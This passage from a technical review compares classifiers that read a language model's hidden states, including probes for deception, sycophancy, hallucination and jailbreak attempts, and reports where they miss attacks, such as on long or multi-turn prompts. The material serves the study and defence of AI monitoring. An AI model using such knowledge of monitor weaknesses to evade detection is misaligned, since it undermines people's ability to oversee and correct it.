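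The multi-turn attacks come closer to that case, since they start out harmless and become harmful over several turns. Rolling attention missed 26% of them. The moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless security conversations, so it would be of little use in practice. These results are less certain than the others because the training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, and the false alarm rates for these conversations change in steps of 1.64 percentage points, which implies a test set of about 61 conversations.

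Training on long texts also works. The attention probe then missed 1.34% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.17% of long ordinary prompts. But this raised the training cost 22-fold, because the hidden states don't fit in the accelerators' memory. For a model with 8,192 features, one layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Both designs they selected resembled MultiMax. The later one also uses the lowest value over the tokens. It missed 4.76% of long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. The search's validation data included some long texts, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can work on long prompts when none were used to develop it.

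Kramár and colleagues rank the designs overall by a weighted average of their error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Rolling attention scores 2.64% and plain attention 3.53%. To check that the difference wasn't due to a lucky training run, they trained each design 100 times and resampled the results. Rolling attention beat plain attention in more than 99% of comparisons but was level with the AlphaEvolve design.

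But the ranking depends on the weights. Under an earlier scheme that counted missed attacks one-fifth as much, the scores were 0.88% for rolling attention and 0.94% for plain attention, even though rolling attention missed 10% of long attacks and plain attention missed 92%. The individual error rates are more useful to an operator who expects long attacks.

The linear probes in this comparison may also be weaker than they need to be. On a separate group of public datasets, with Gemma-2 9B as the monitored model and no distribution shift, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear classifier, reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Their attention probe scored 0.975, about 0.03 higher than the better linear classifier, and its extra neural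 network may account for some of that gain. The rolling version did no better than plain attention on these datasets.

### One model, three behaviours

McKenzie and colleagues found that rolling means underperformed, while Kramár and colleagues got their best results from a probe that uses them. The two comparisons differ in text length and in whether the evidence is spread through the text or concentrated in one passage. They also differ in monitored model, training data and probe design, so we can't tell from them which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

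Bajwa and Poesio (2026) held more of this constant in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim. For the last-token and mean probes, they found the direction w either by logistic regression or by subtracting one class's average hidden state from the other's. For attention pooling, they used only logistic regression.

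On real conversations labelled as high-stakes or low-stakes, mean pooling with logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774, followed by attention pooling with 0.755. Both last-token probes scored about 0.69. These results are consistent with McKenzie and colleagues' claim that the evidence for high stakes is spread over the text.

The ranking reversed for sycophancy. On arithmetic questions, which differed from the training topics, the last-token probe that used class averages scored highest, at 0.879, and both mean-pooled probes came last. The replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", so almost all of the relevant information is in the final words, and averaging over the tokens dilutes it with the shared opening. Attention pooling scored close to the best probes, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer token.

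This artificial format may partly explain the result. Bajwa and Poesio also note that a probe could partly be detecting whether the reply repeats the user's claim. They included honest agreements among the negative examples to discourage this, but didn't test those cases separately.

For deception, logistic regression on the mean of the tokens' activations scored highest over the two test sets combined, at 0.722, while logistic regression on the last token scored 0.571. Training the last-token probe with class averages instead raised its score to 0.696. The ranking of pooling methods can therefore depend on the training method. The deception training examples typically had only six tokens to pool.

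Bajwa and Poesio's scores on high-stakes conversations are also much lower than the 0.95 that McKenzie and colleagues report for their attention probe on the same dataset. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap arises because they monitored a smaller model, but model size probably explains at most part of it. When McKenzie and colleagues trained an attention probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model, its average score over all six test sets fell only from 0.916 to 0.887. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer than half as many training examples and a different rule for choosing the layer.

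### The layer still has to be chosen in advance

With attention pooling or a maximum, different tokens can determine the score in different texts, but the layer is the same for every text, and researchers have to choose it before training the final probe. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation with an early probe design, although layer 30 did better in a later run. Accuracy changed only slightly between nearby layers, so the difference probably didn't matter.

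Bajwa and Poesio's procedure selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. These differences are a weak reason to read several layers, because the deception probe's cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. On the training distribution, one layer near 20 would have worked almost equally well for all three targets.

Those near-perfect scores also can't be used to tell which layer will work best on different data. At the chosen layer, no probe scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying, a deception test in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio also chose each layer using a mean-pooled probe, which may have put the last-token probes at a disadvantage.

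A single-layer probe cannot read other layers, even if the evidence for a new task or in an unusual text is easier to read there. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare their designs with probes that read every layer.

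## How can a classifier combine the layers at one token?

If a classifier reads every layer at one token, nobody has to choose the layer in advance. The simplest such classifier averages the scores of separate linear probes, one per layer. The most elaborate uses a small transformer that can weight the layers differently for each text. Reading all the layers usually helps a little, but the transformer has not shown a clear advantage over a linear probe that reads the same layers.

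### Averaging, concatenating and weighting

The first method trains a separate linear probe at each of the L layers and averages their scores for token n:

(1/L) Σ (w(ℓ)·h(ℓ, n) + b(ℓ))

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use this average as one of several probes for detecting statements that a model believes to be false. They read six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and leave out layers where the probe does little better than guessing, which they define as a training loss of 0.6 or more. Half of their training examples contain falsehoods, and a probe that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

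The second method joins the layers' hidden states end to end into one long vector, which is called concatenation, and trains a single linear probe on it:

p = σ(Σ w(ℓ)·h(ℓ, n) + b)

Averaging and concatenation both compute a weighted sum of the same activations. Averaging fits each layer's weights separately, while concatenation fits them together and can learn to subtract one layer from another.

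Suppose one feature varies with the topic of the text, with a standard deviation of 2. Layer 20 adds a contribution to this feature that averages 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the feature has an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.5 at layer 19. Averaging the two layers gives 0.57, which is worse than layer 20 alone. Subtracting layer 19 from layer 20 removes the topic and gives 0.92. The gain in a real model may be much smaller, because a probe on layer 20 could use thousands of other features to cancel out the topic.

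A classifier could also read the changes between layers, h(ℓ, n) − h(ℓ−1, n), instead of the hidden states. This gives a linear classifier no new information, because any weighted sum of the changes is also a weighted sum of the hidden states, but it could make training easier. A nonlinear classifier could use properties such as the size of each change, which no weighted sum can compute.

The third method learns a weight for each layer. One version trains the per-layer probes first, then fits a logistic regression to their scores. Another takes a weighted average of the hidden states and applies one linear probe to the result. The second version needs very few parameters, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Both versions use the same layer weights for every text once training ends.

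Attention across layers removes that last restriction but uses many more parameters. The table lists the counts for a monitored model with 32 layers and 4,096 features.

| Classifier | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,097 |
| Learned average of hidden states, then one linear probe | 4,129 |
| Linear probe on concatenated layers | 131,073 |
| Average of 32 linear probes | 131,104 |
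| Logistic regression on the scores of 32 linear probes | 131,137 |
| Attention across layers (CLAP), one transformer layer | about 862,000 |
| Attention across layers (CLAP), two transformer layers | about 1.1 million |

### Anthropic's linear probe on all layers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe on activations concatenated across layers to defend Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The paper focuses on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores each token as the model generates it, so the operator can stop a response partway through.

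Let z(n) be the probe's score for token n before σ is applied. A high score on a single token could trigger a false alarm, so during training Cunningham and colleagues replace each score with z̄(n), the average score over the latest 16 tokens. After training, they use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The labels create another problem, because they apply to a whole exchange between user and model. A harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those tokens low scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token:

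loss = Σ a(n) × cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄(n)))

The weights a(n) are the same as in the softmax-weighted mean with τ = 1, computed from the smoothed scores, but here they combine losses instead of scores.

Suppose 90 of an exchange's 100 smoothed scores are −4 and the other 10 are +3. The 10 high scores together get 99% of the weight.

| True label | Unweighted mean loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
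| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.32 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is close to zero because the probe has detected the harmful part. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores are a false alarm, and the weighted loss is almost ten times the unweighted loss. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm is enough to stop a response.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. They set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When the probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every version of the probe that read fewer layers did worse. The probe nearly matched a separate text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Leaving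 out either the smoothing or the weighted loss made the probe worse.

This is the most direct evidence that several layers can be better than one, but it is incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues plot the results for fewer layers but don't give the numbers, and they don't explain how they chose which layers to keep. It is also unclear whether the 1.4% is a share of all attacks or only of those that drew a harmful answer, so it can't be converted into a detection rate. The 1.4% may also be too low, because they count an attack as blocked even if the probe flags it only at the end of a harmful response.

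The test exchanges were cut off at 20,000 tokens, so we don't know how the probe would do on longer texts. Kramár and colleagues found that a moving average produced many false alarms on long prompts, but their probe read only one layer and was trained without smoothing.

The paper's headline figures are for a larger system, in which the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a slower classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper also gives a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand queries, which means that attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. It isn't the share of attacks detected.

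The full system uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the version that Cunningham and colleagues compared against had a similar overhead, the new system would add about 0.8%. A system with two text classifiers and no probe refused 0.036% of real traffic, so the probe's advantage over that system was lower compute use, not fewer refusals.

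To read 4,096 features from each of 32 layers, the probe itself needs about 262,000 arithmetic operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion, or about 30,000 times as many.

### How Cross-Layer Attention Probing works

In Anthropic's probe, each layer's weights stay fixed after training. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, propose a classifier that can rely on different layers for different texts. Their method, CLAP, tries to detect hallucinations, which here means wrong answers. For Llama-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 features, it works as follows:

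1. Record the hidden state at the last token of the response after each layer, giving 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.
2. Multiply each vector by the same learned matrix to shorten it to 128 numbers.
3. Add a learned vector of 128 numbers, known as a classification token, at the start of the sequence.
4. Pass the 33 vectors through one or two transformer layers, where attention lets each vector take in information from the others.
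5. Apply a linear classifier to the final value of the classification token.

The attention step weights layers much as attention pooling weights tokens, so a layer's weight depends on the text.

The matrix in step 2 has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 parameters, more than half the total for the version with one transformer layer. Suresh and colleagues write that a two-layer CLAP has only 15,000 parameters for a monitored model with 2 billion parameters, but this must be an error, since their own table lists 930,000 for Gemma-2B. They estimate that the larger version for Llama-7B takes about 40 million operations, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe on one layer. That is about 0.3% of the operations Llama-7B uses to produce one token, and CLAP runs only once per response.

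### Results on five models

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table gives the mean AUROC under greedy decoding, in which each model always chose its most probable next token. The entropy baseline uses only the model's output probabilities. The attention-head baseline is a linear probe on the output of one part of an attention step, chosen on validation data.

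| Monitored model | Entropy | Attention head | Linear, last layer | Nonlinear, last layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.786 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.697 | 0.666 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP beats the linear probe on all five models, by 0.001 to 0.025. With test sets of this size, the average for Llama-7B has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so a gain of 0.004 is weak evidence that CLAP is better. Another baseline beats CLAP on two of the models. On Gemma-2B, that baseline is the attention-head probe, which could be applied at any layer, while the other two probes used only the last layer.

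For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy baseline has the highest average score, but results differ widely between the two tasks in that average. On TriviaQA, CLAP scores 0.863, while entropy and the linear probe both score 0.833. On StrategyQA, entropy scores 0.560 and CLAP scores 0.500, which is no better than chance. Suresh and colleagues left out Natural Questions because more than 95% of the model's answers to it were wrong.

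### Is the gain just from avoiding the last layer?

The last layer is often not the best one, so choosing a better layer for the linear probe might close the gap. Suresh and colleagues tested this only on data from outside the training domain. They trained on one of five datasets and tested on another, which gave 20 pairs. They compared CLAP with four ways of using separate linear probes at every layer. The table shows how much higher CLAP's AUROC was, in percent.

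| Monitored model | Last layer | Best layer on validation data | Most confident layer for each response | Majority vote of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

Choosing the layer on validation data removes about two thirds of CLAP's advantage. The remaining 1.4% gain is an increase of about 0.01 at an AUROC of 0.70, and Suresh and colleagues don't report how much the gains vary between pairs or training runs. They also don't compare CLAP with the layer chosen on validation data within the training domain, where its gains over the last layer are already small.

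Picking the most confident probe for each response does better still, beating CLAP on two of the five models and the single best layer on four. This is some evidence that the most useful layer varies between responses, although a probe's confidence could be informative even if the same layer were always the most useful. The majority vote does worse, perhaps because it ignores how confident each probe is. Averaging the scores would keep that information, but Suresh and colleagues don't test it.

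### Does attention help if a linear probe reads the same layers?

To test whether the attention step helps, Suresh and colleagues also tried simpler classifiers that read all the layers. One takes the largest value of each feature across the layers. Another shortens each layer's hidden state, concatenates the results and applies a linear classifier. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-7B, along with that of the last-layer probe from the earlier experiment. The last two columns give the results of training on one dataset and testing on questions about which country a city is in.

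| Classifier | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer | 0.820 | 0.859 | not given | not given |
| Largest value over layers | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Concatenated, 128 features per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| Concatenated, all 4,096 features | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, one transformer layer | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.544 | 0.528 |
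| CLAP, two transformer layers | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

Within the training domain, concatenation beats both versions of CLAP. It also beats the last-layer probe by about 0.01, so the extra layers seem to help, but the attention step doesn't seem to. Suresh and colleagues argue that CLAP's advantage appears on new domains. On one of the two transfers, the larger CLAP leads concatenation by at least 0.014, but its standard deviation over three training runs is 0.026. On the other, the two score about the same. All of these transfer scores are close to chance.

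Shortening the hidden states makes little difference, as expected. A linear classifier on 32 layers has 32 weight vectors, which span at most 32 dimensions, so a learned projection to 128 dimensions can preserve every weighted sum the classifier uses.

### Detecting wrong answers among several attempts

To help CLAP tell right attempts at a question from wrong ones, Suresh and colleagues sampled eight or ten extra responses to each question and added them to the training data. On sampled test responses from Llama-7B, this raised CLAP's AUROC from 0.743 to 0.899 and the linear probe's from 0.758 to 0.888. The change in training data affected AUROC far more than the choice of classifier did. With the added responses, CLAP beat the linear probe on all five models, by 0.002 to 0.031, though the attention-head probe was again slightly better on Gemma-2B.

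For some models, the order of the training data affected the score more than the choice of classifier did. Suresh and colleagues put all the responses to a question in the same training batch, the group of examples that the optimiser processes together. When they shuffled the responses instead, CLAP's score on Llama-7B fell to 0.813 and the linear probe's fell to 0.775. On Gemma-2B, the order made almost no difference.

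These scores appear to pool the responses to all questions, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising hard questions. Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP more directly by using it to improve the model's answers. When CLAP flagged an answer, they replaced it with one from DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. Over three models and two tasks, this raised the share of correct answers from 42.1% to 53.8%. Using DoLa for every question raised it to 49.1%.

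But a linear probe on the last layer gives most of the benefit. On Llama-7B, 61.1% of answers were correct with CLAP and 60.2% with the linear probe. On Alpaca-7B, the figures were 53.4% and 51.6%.

### Many layers or many tokens?

All of these CLAP results come from the last token, where the signal is often weaker than at the exact answer. Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with attention pooling over the last 20 tokens at a single layer, using Gemma-2B and 2,000 training examples from TriviaQA. Attention pooling at the best layer scored higher on new TriviaQA questions (0.777 versus 0.763), but CLAP scored higher on the questions about cities (0.790 versus 0.723, with standard deviations of about 0.04).

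A logistic regression trained to combine the attention-pooling probes from all the layers, a form of learned layer weights, scored 0.773 on TriviaQA and only 0.664 on cities. This was worse than using the single-layer classifier. The regression combined the probes' final scores, after pooling had already discarded most of the detail about individual tokens.

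## How does a classifier treat the grid as an image?

ACT-ViT is a classifier that reads every layer and every token of a response together, using an architecture from image recognition. Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025 as a detector of wrong answers. On their data, it beats the best single-position linear probe by an average of 0.017 AUROC, or 0.028 when it also trains on other datasets and models. The image-like design may not be responsible for the gain, because in a later test by another group, a classifier that pooled the tokens of a single layer did at least as well.

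### Layers and tokens as pixels

A colour photograph is a block of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat an activation tensor the same way, with layers as the height, tokens as the width and features as the channels. Each layer–token position is then a pixel with 4,096 channels instead of three.

Treating the grid as an image lets designers borrow tools from computer vision. ACT-ViT is based on the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors to a transformer. Attention lets each patch take in information from all the others. Frasca and Bar-Shalom, in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, describe this choice as an inductive bias, meaning an assumption that a designer builds into a network so that it doesn't have to learn everything from examples.

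### From activation tensor to score

For a 100-token response from Llama-3-8B, ACT-ViT works as follows:

1. Max-pooling divides the 32 layers into eight groups of four. For each token and each feature, it keeps the highest of the four values in a group.
2. A linear adapter multiplies each of the remaining 800 vectors by the same learned matrix, which shortens it from 4,096 numbers to, say, 128.
3. The classifier cuts the 8 × 100 grid into patches of equal size. A patch might cover one position, or all eight layer groups at one token.
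4. It adds learned position encodings, which are vectors that mark where each position lies within its patch and where each patch lies in the grid. Without them, attention would treat the patches as an unordered set.
5. A shared linear layer turns each patch into one vector, and a small transformer processes the sequence of patches and produces a score for the response.

The table follows the tensor through these steps, with patches that cover all eight layer groups at one token.

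| Stage | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation tensor | 32 × 100 × 4,096 | 13,107,200 |
| After max-pooling | 8 × 100 × 4,096 | 3,276,800 |
| After the linear adapter | 8 × 100 × 128 | 102,400 |
| Cut into patches | 100 × 1,024 | 102,400 |
| After the shared linear layer | 100 × 128 | 12,800 |

With these sizes, the adapter has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights. With three standard transformer layers, the whole classifier has about 1.3 million parameters. ACT-ViT is therefore close in size to the larger version of CLAP, although it reads 3,200 hidden states instead of 32.

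Each monitored model has its own adapter, but all the models share one backbone, which is everything after the adapter. The models need separate adapters because their features don't correspond. One could reorder or rotate a model's features without changing its behaviour. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that a shared adapter would have to handle every possible ordering, while a separate adapter only has to learn one. One can also attach a new adapter to a trained backbone to monitor a model that the backbone wasn't trained on.

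### What max-pooling throws away

Max-pooling works on each feature separately, so the pooled vector can combine features from different layers and may not match the hidden state at any of them. Suppose a model has two layers and two features. One text has hidden states (2, 0) and then (0, 2), and another has (2, 2) at both layers. A linear probe that subtracts the second feature from the first gives 2 and −2 for the first text, and 0 at both layers for the second. After max-pooling, both texts become (2, 2), so a classifier that receives only the pooled vector can't distinguish them.

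Taking the maximum also treats positive and negative values differently. If a feature has the values −3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 over four layers, the maximum keeps 0.1 and discards the −3, even if the −3 was the informative value. Averaging the four layers would give −0.8, which still reflects the −3, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't report a comparison with averaging.

Pooling loses less information when the pooled layers are similar, and the residual stream makes neighbouring layers similar. This is a good reason to pool layers instead of tokens, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues pool only the layers in their main experiments. Pooling before the adapter also reduces computation, since the adapter then processes 800 vectors instead of 3,200. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may discard useful information and suggest looking for a better way to shrink the tensor.

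Pooling the tokens as well seems to lower AUROC only slightly on short answers. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) reran ACT-ViT's released code on answers of at most 64 tokens. Keeping up to 100 token positions instead of pooling them to 20 raised AUROC by 0.003 on one dataset and 0.012 on another. But both versions pooled the layers into eight groups, so this experiment doesn't show how much the layer pooling discards.

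### How patch size sets the cost

Attention compares every patch with every other patch, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of patches. The table lists the patch shapes that Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried, again with 128 features per position.

| Patch shape (layer groups × tokens) | Patches | Numbers in each patch | Pairs that attention compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 800 | 128 | 640,000 |
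| 2 × 1 or 1 × 2 | 400 | 256 | 160,000 |
| 4 × 1 or 1 × 4 | 200 | 512 | 40,000 |
| 8 × 1 or 4 × 2 | 100 | 1,024 | 10,000 |

Going from 800 patches to 100 reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 64. The classifier's total computation falls by less, because other parts of the transformer work on each patch separately and the adapter runs before the classifier divides the grid into patches. With three transformer layers of width 128, the transformer needs about 960 million multiplications for 800 patches and 67 million for 100. The adapter needs another 420 million in both cases, so the total falls by a factor of about 2.8.

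Larger patches are somewhat less flexible. With 1 × 1 patches, attention can weight a single layer group at a single token, but with 8 × 1 patches it can only weight whole tokens, because a linear layer has already combined all the layer groups at each token. That layer uses the same weights for every token and every text.

### Where the image analogy breaks down

Image classifiers reuse the same weights across a picture because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Something similar may be true along the token axis, since the exact answer can appear early in one response and late in another.

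Treating the grid as an image is harder to justify along the layer axis than along the token axis. Layers run in a fixed order, so a pattern at layer 5 may mean something quite different from the same pattern at layer 25. ACT-ViT's position encodings let it learn this difference, but its adapter still applies the same matrix at every layer.

The grid also doesn't resize like a photograph, because the published pooling procedure adds padding and then takes the maximum over blocks of equal size. A 100-token response fills all 100 token positions, but a 101-token response is padded to 200 and pooled in pairs, so it fills only 51. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and fills seven of the eight layer groups. The seventh group therefore holds Qwen's final layers but Llama's second-to-last group of layers, although the backbone uses the same position encoding for both.

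The patch shapes suggest that ACT-ViT depends less on the image analogy than its name implies. A patch in an ordinary Vision Transformer is a small square, which helps the network pick up local two-dimensional patterns such as edges. With 1 × 1 patches, ACT-ViT is a transformer that reads a list of 800 vectors labelled with their positions. With 8 × 1 patches, it reads a sequence of tokens, each with its layers joined together. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried three shapes when training on one dataset, and only 4 × 2 covers more than one layer group and more than one token. None of the five shapes they tried in joint training does. They chose the shape using validation data and don't report which one they chose.

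### Results on three models and five datasets

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on the same 15 combinations of model and dataset as in their heatmaps. Each combination has 10,000 training examples, of which they set aside 2,000 for validation, and most have 10,000 test examples. They trained a separate ACT-ViT on each combination and another jointly on all 15.

The table gives AUROCs for the best linear probe, the separately trained ACT-ViT and the jointly trained ACT-ViT, in that order. The probe reads one layer and one of six token positions.

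| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.800 / 0.834 / 0.843 | 0.811 / 0.843 / 0.856 | 0.871 / 0.910 / 0.910 |
| HotpotQA | 0.827 / 0.836 / 0.843 | 0.797 / 0.813 / 0.827 | 0.806 / 0.880 / 0.876 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.668 / 0.658 / 0.702 | 0.706 / 0.700 / 0.723 | 0.750 / 0.764 / 0.783 |
| Movies | 0.756 / 0.788 / 0.796 | 0.836 / 0.832 / 0.848 | 0.932 / 0.946 / 0.951 |
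| IMDB | 0.976 / 0.976 / 0.970 | 0.936 / 0.937 / 0.941 | 0.938 / 0.947 / 0.962 |

The separately trained version is the fairer test of whether reading the whole grid helps, because it learns from the same examples as the probe. It scores an average of 0.017 higher than the probe, but shows no gain in four of the 15 cases: Mistral on IMDB and on HotpotQA with documents, and Llama on Movies and on HotpotQA with documents.

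This comparison slightly favours the probe because it uses whichever token position scored best on the test data. The average gain is 0.019 over the probe that Bar-Shalom and colleagues chose using validation data.

The gain is also uneven. TriviaQA and HotpotQA without documents account for 80% of the total, and Qwen on HotpotQA alone accounts for 29%. On IMDB, where the probes already score above 0.93, the average gain is 0.004.

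One plausible explanation is that ACT-ViT locates the exact answer by itself. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probe at the exact answer token scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama 3. The separately trained ACT-ViT scored 0.834 and 0.843 without being given the answer's position. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different sets of responses, but it suggests that ACT-ViT recovers much of the signal that a probe at a fixed token position misses.

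### What joint training adds

Joint training raises the average gain over the probe from 0.017 to 0.028 and improves on separate training in 12 of the 15 cases. Mistral on IMDB is the only case where joint training shows no gain over the probe.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the joint training with three random seeds. The standard deviations were at most 0.0063, and the average gain was 0.027. On IMDB, the small gain for Llama disappeared, with an average of 0.9357 against the probe's 0.9358. They don't report repeated runs for the separately trained version, so its smallest differences from the probe could easily be noise.

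The jointly trained version learns from 15 times as many examples, while each probe learns from one dataset. A simpler classifier might therefore gain some of the extra 0.011 if it also trained on more data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that different models and datasets share a signal for wrong answers, but for a given model, the joint training set adds both its responses to four other datasets and the responses of two other models. Training on one model's responses to all five datasets would show whether the other models' responses contribute anything.

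Half of the improvement from joint training comes from HotpotQA with documents, where the average gain across the three models is 0.029, compared with 0.007 on the other datasets. The two HotpotQA datasets draw on the same collection of questions, so training on the version without documents may be particularly useful for the version with them. The paper doesn't report whether a question could appear in the training data for one and the test data for the other, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

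### A plain network on the same input

To check whether the architecture matters, Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained ACT-MLP, which flattens the same max-pooled tensor into one vector and passes it to an ordinary neural network. The table gives average AUROCs over the 15 combinations.

| Classifier | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-position linear probe | 0.827 | – |
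| ACT-MLP | 0.792 | 0.794 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.844 | 0.855 |

ACT-MLP usually does worse than a linear probe that reads a single hidden state. In both versions, it beats the probe chosen on validation data in only one case, Qwen on HotpotQA. So reading more of the grid can make a classifier worse.

The control is too weak to show that the vision-based design helps, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues take the result as clear support for it. The flattened vector has about 3.3 million numbers. If the network's first layer has 128 units, the smaller of the two widths they tried, that layer alone has 419 million weights to fit with 8,000 examples. ACT-ViT has about 1.3 million parameters in total because it uses the same weights at every position. The result shows that sharing weights matters, but many designs unrelated to images also share weights. A stronger control would keep the adapter and replace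 the Vision Transformer with something simpler, such as attention pooling over the 800 positions.

The ACT-MLP control helps explain the benefit of joint training. Joint training raises ACT-MLP's average by only 0.002, compared with 0.011 for ACT-ViT. ACT-MLP has no adapters, so unrelated features from Mistral and Qwen enter through the same input.

### Does it need the hidden states?

The same research group had already built LOS-Net, which detects wrong answers from output probabilities alone (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025, *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*). At each token, LOS-Net takes the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities in sorted order, plus the probability and rank of the token the model generated. A transformer with about a million parameters then processes this sequence.

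LOS-Net does far better than simple summaries of the probabilities. For Mistral on IMDB, it scores 0.947, compared with 0.62 for the best method without training. Much of its information comes from the tokens the model didn't choose. On six combinations of model and dataset, it averages 0.801, versus 0.759 for a similar transformer given only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks.

In the ACT-ViT paper, the jointly trained ACT-ViT scores higher than LOS-Net for all three models on HotpotQA, Movies and IMDB, by 0.023 to 0.139 across the nine comparisons.

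| Classifier | Input | Average AUROC over the nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| LOS-Net | Output probabilities | 0.812 |
| Best single-position linear probe | One hidden state | 0.867 |
| ACT-ViT, trained separately | All hidden states, pooled | 0.884 |
| ACT-ViT, trained jointly | All hidden states, pooled | 0.891 |

The linear probe also beats LOS-Net in all nine cases and closes 70% of the gap between LOS-Net and the jointly trained ACT-ViT. Most of ACT-ViT's advantage therefore comes from access to hidden states, which even a simple classifier can use. LOS-Net is still useful when hidden states are unavailable, although providers may reveal far fewer than 1,000 probabilities per token.

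### A comparison with one layer's pooled tokens

Every linear probe in the ACT-ViT experiments reads a single token. None pools the tokens of one layer, so the results don't show whether ACT-ViT gains from reading many layers or only from reading many tokens.

Sharma and colleagues provide a comparison that nearly fills this gap. They record each feature's highest value over all tokens at one layer, along with its 5th and 95th percentiles. They appear to include the same percentiles for the change between that layer and the next, so the classifier isn't strictly limited to one layer. They compress these values to 896 numbers and classify them with a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees.

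The two datasets are TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and TyDiQA-GP, in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The monitored models are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. No question appears in both the training and test data.

| Classifier | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA-GP |
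|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-ViT, trained separately | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.891 | 0.794 |
| ACT-ViT, trained jointly | 0.831 | 0.777 | 0.868 | 0.772 |
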